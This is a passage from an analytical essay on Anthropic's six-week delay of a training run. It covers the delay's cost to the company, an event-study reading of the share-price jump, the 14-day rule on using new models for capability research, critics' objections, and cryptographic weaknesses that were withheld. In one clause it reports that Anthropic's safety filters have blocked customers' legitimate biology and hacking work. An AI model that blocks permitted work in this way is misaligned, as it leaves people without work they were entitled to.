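Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash and obligations. Anthropic could easily have absorbed such a delay in November. Its revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so losing all of it for 90 days would have cost about $17 billion, or 7% of its cash.

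The postponement will cost far less than that. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost about $780 million at the third quarter's rate of sales. The cost could be higher if Anthropic is much larger by the time the model is ready, or if some customers leave for a rival. Either way, the company could still pay its suppliers.

The case therefore offers little evidence about the effect of debt and more about the effect of impatient shareholders, since Anthropic had just gained many new ones who bought shares expecting rapid growth. But even this pressure was mild, because those shareholders can't replace most of the board.

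Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided to postpone the run. Since pretraining was due in November, the company may well have decided before the listing on November 19. If so, it accepted a delay while it still had shares to sell, which required more confidence than doing so afterward. But it also announced the delay only when the news could no longer lower the price of the offering.

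Anthropic had other reasons to wait. Better security protects the owners' investment as well as the public, because a thief who copied the parameters would get a model that was very expensive to train. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, making Anthropic less likely to fall behind. Politics may also have contributed. Johnson reported that a backlash against AI had helped define the midterm elections earlier that month, and that the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make regulation a top priority.

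### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they closed at $106.45, up $14.57, or 15.9%. The rise alone does not show that investors reward caution.

Economists would examine that idea with an event study, which measures how much a piece of news changed a share's price. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of daily prices. From this they work out the return they would have expected on the day of the news, and subtract it from what happened:

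abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market rises 1%, the share's expected return is 1.5%, so a 15.9% rise means an abnormal return of 14.4 percentage points. The economists then compare this with the share's usual abnormal returns. A figure of 14.4 is extraordinary if these are usually within two points of zero, but it could easily be chance if they often reach ten.

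Nobody could properly estimate the normal pattern for Anthropic's shares, because they had traded on only six days before the announcement, which gives five returns from one closing price to the next. Those six days were also turbulent. Tangermann put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the listing price, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. If the two figures count shares in the same way, the price rose about 17% that day. Fortune reported that it was back near the listing price on the second day. A 15.9% rise may therefore have been fairly normal for these shares.

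The small number of shares on the market could have made these swings larger. Anthropic and its early backers had sold only about 5% of the company in the listing, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a moderate increase in demand could raise the price a lot.

A rise in the whole market can't easily explain the jump. If Anthropic's shares moved 1.5 times as much as the market, the market would have had to rise more than 10% in a day. News about Anthropic itself could explain it. The essay contained several decisions and a plan for legislation. Over the same weekend, according to Nolan, people in the industry were passing on rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, but an investor who believed them might have concluded that Anthropic's models were further ahead than anyone had realized.

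The timing also suggests that the delay was not the only cause of the day's gain. Amodei published the essay before the market opened, and investors usually react to simple news within minutes, yet more than half of the gain came after the opening. This is only weak evidence, since the essay ran to more than 4,000 words and some investors may have needed time to digest it.

The rise also seems too large for a six-week delay to explain. Suppose shareholders value Anthropic at its chance of survival multiplied by its worth if it survives. To add 15.9% to its value, the delay would have to raise that chance from, say, 80% to almost 93%. Hardly anyone thinks six weeks of work on security and alignment could raise it that much. The episode is weak evidence that shareholders did not punish a short delay, but they might react differently to a long one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

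### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his essay, Amodei defended the length of the postponement, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Research by METR partly supports him. ABC News reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. But METR attributed much of the speed to help from AI, which is what worries Anthropic's critics.

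The 14-day rule addresses that worry. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is an experiment and does not cover safety research. In February, Anthropic waited only 24 hours before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely.

Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period for significantly more capable models, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and that a government agency be able to lengthen it. Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Competition alone could also explain the difference, because a law would make Anthropic's American rivals wait too.

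Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic would no longer be able to stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. By the same arithmetic, the legally required waits that Amodei proposes would give it between 360 and 540 more days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

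Even 84 days is an overestimate, as Häggström acknowledged, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. Anthropic can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, two weeks without it would put the company less than three days behind. The rule is therefore a small burden on Anthropic and does little to slow it. It would matter much more if a new model made research several times faster, which is the situation Amodei fears.

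Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in the essay itself. He called the rule a "first small step", said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and argued that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He also rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. However, he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

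Some of Anthropic's former allies no longer accept that reasoning. A few days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

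A spokesperson responded by pointing to Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety, which doesn't address the critics' main objection. The critics accept, or at least many once did, that Anthropic takes more precautions than some rivals, but they think its success has brought the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Compared with that danger, a six-week delay and a two-week wait are small concessions from a company that has told investors it needs recursive self-improvement to survive.

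### The cryptography findings

The weekend rumors had some basis. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, through their AI research. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated with it. The companies announced no such pause in their joint statement of December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

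It is hard to judge how voluntary this was. The NSA reportedly made a request, not an order, and the companies did not publicly agree to everything it asked for, which suggests they had some freedom. But the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market in June, so both companies knew what might follow a refusal. They also had their own good reasons for secrecy, because they depend on encryption to protect their models and their customers' data.

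Withholding the findings probably cost the two companies little revenue. Researchers who discover a security flaw commonly keep the details private until it is fixed, and neither company earns its money by selling mathematical results. The safeguards could cost more if they also block customers' legitimate work, as Anthropic's filters for biology and hacking have done. The safeguards also matter more than the secrecy if the models on sale can find the same weaknesses again.

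Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, restricting the findings gives defenders a head start of unknown length, much as Project Glasswing did in April. New encryption takes years to install everywhere, so defenders may need a longer head start this time.
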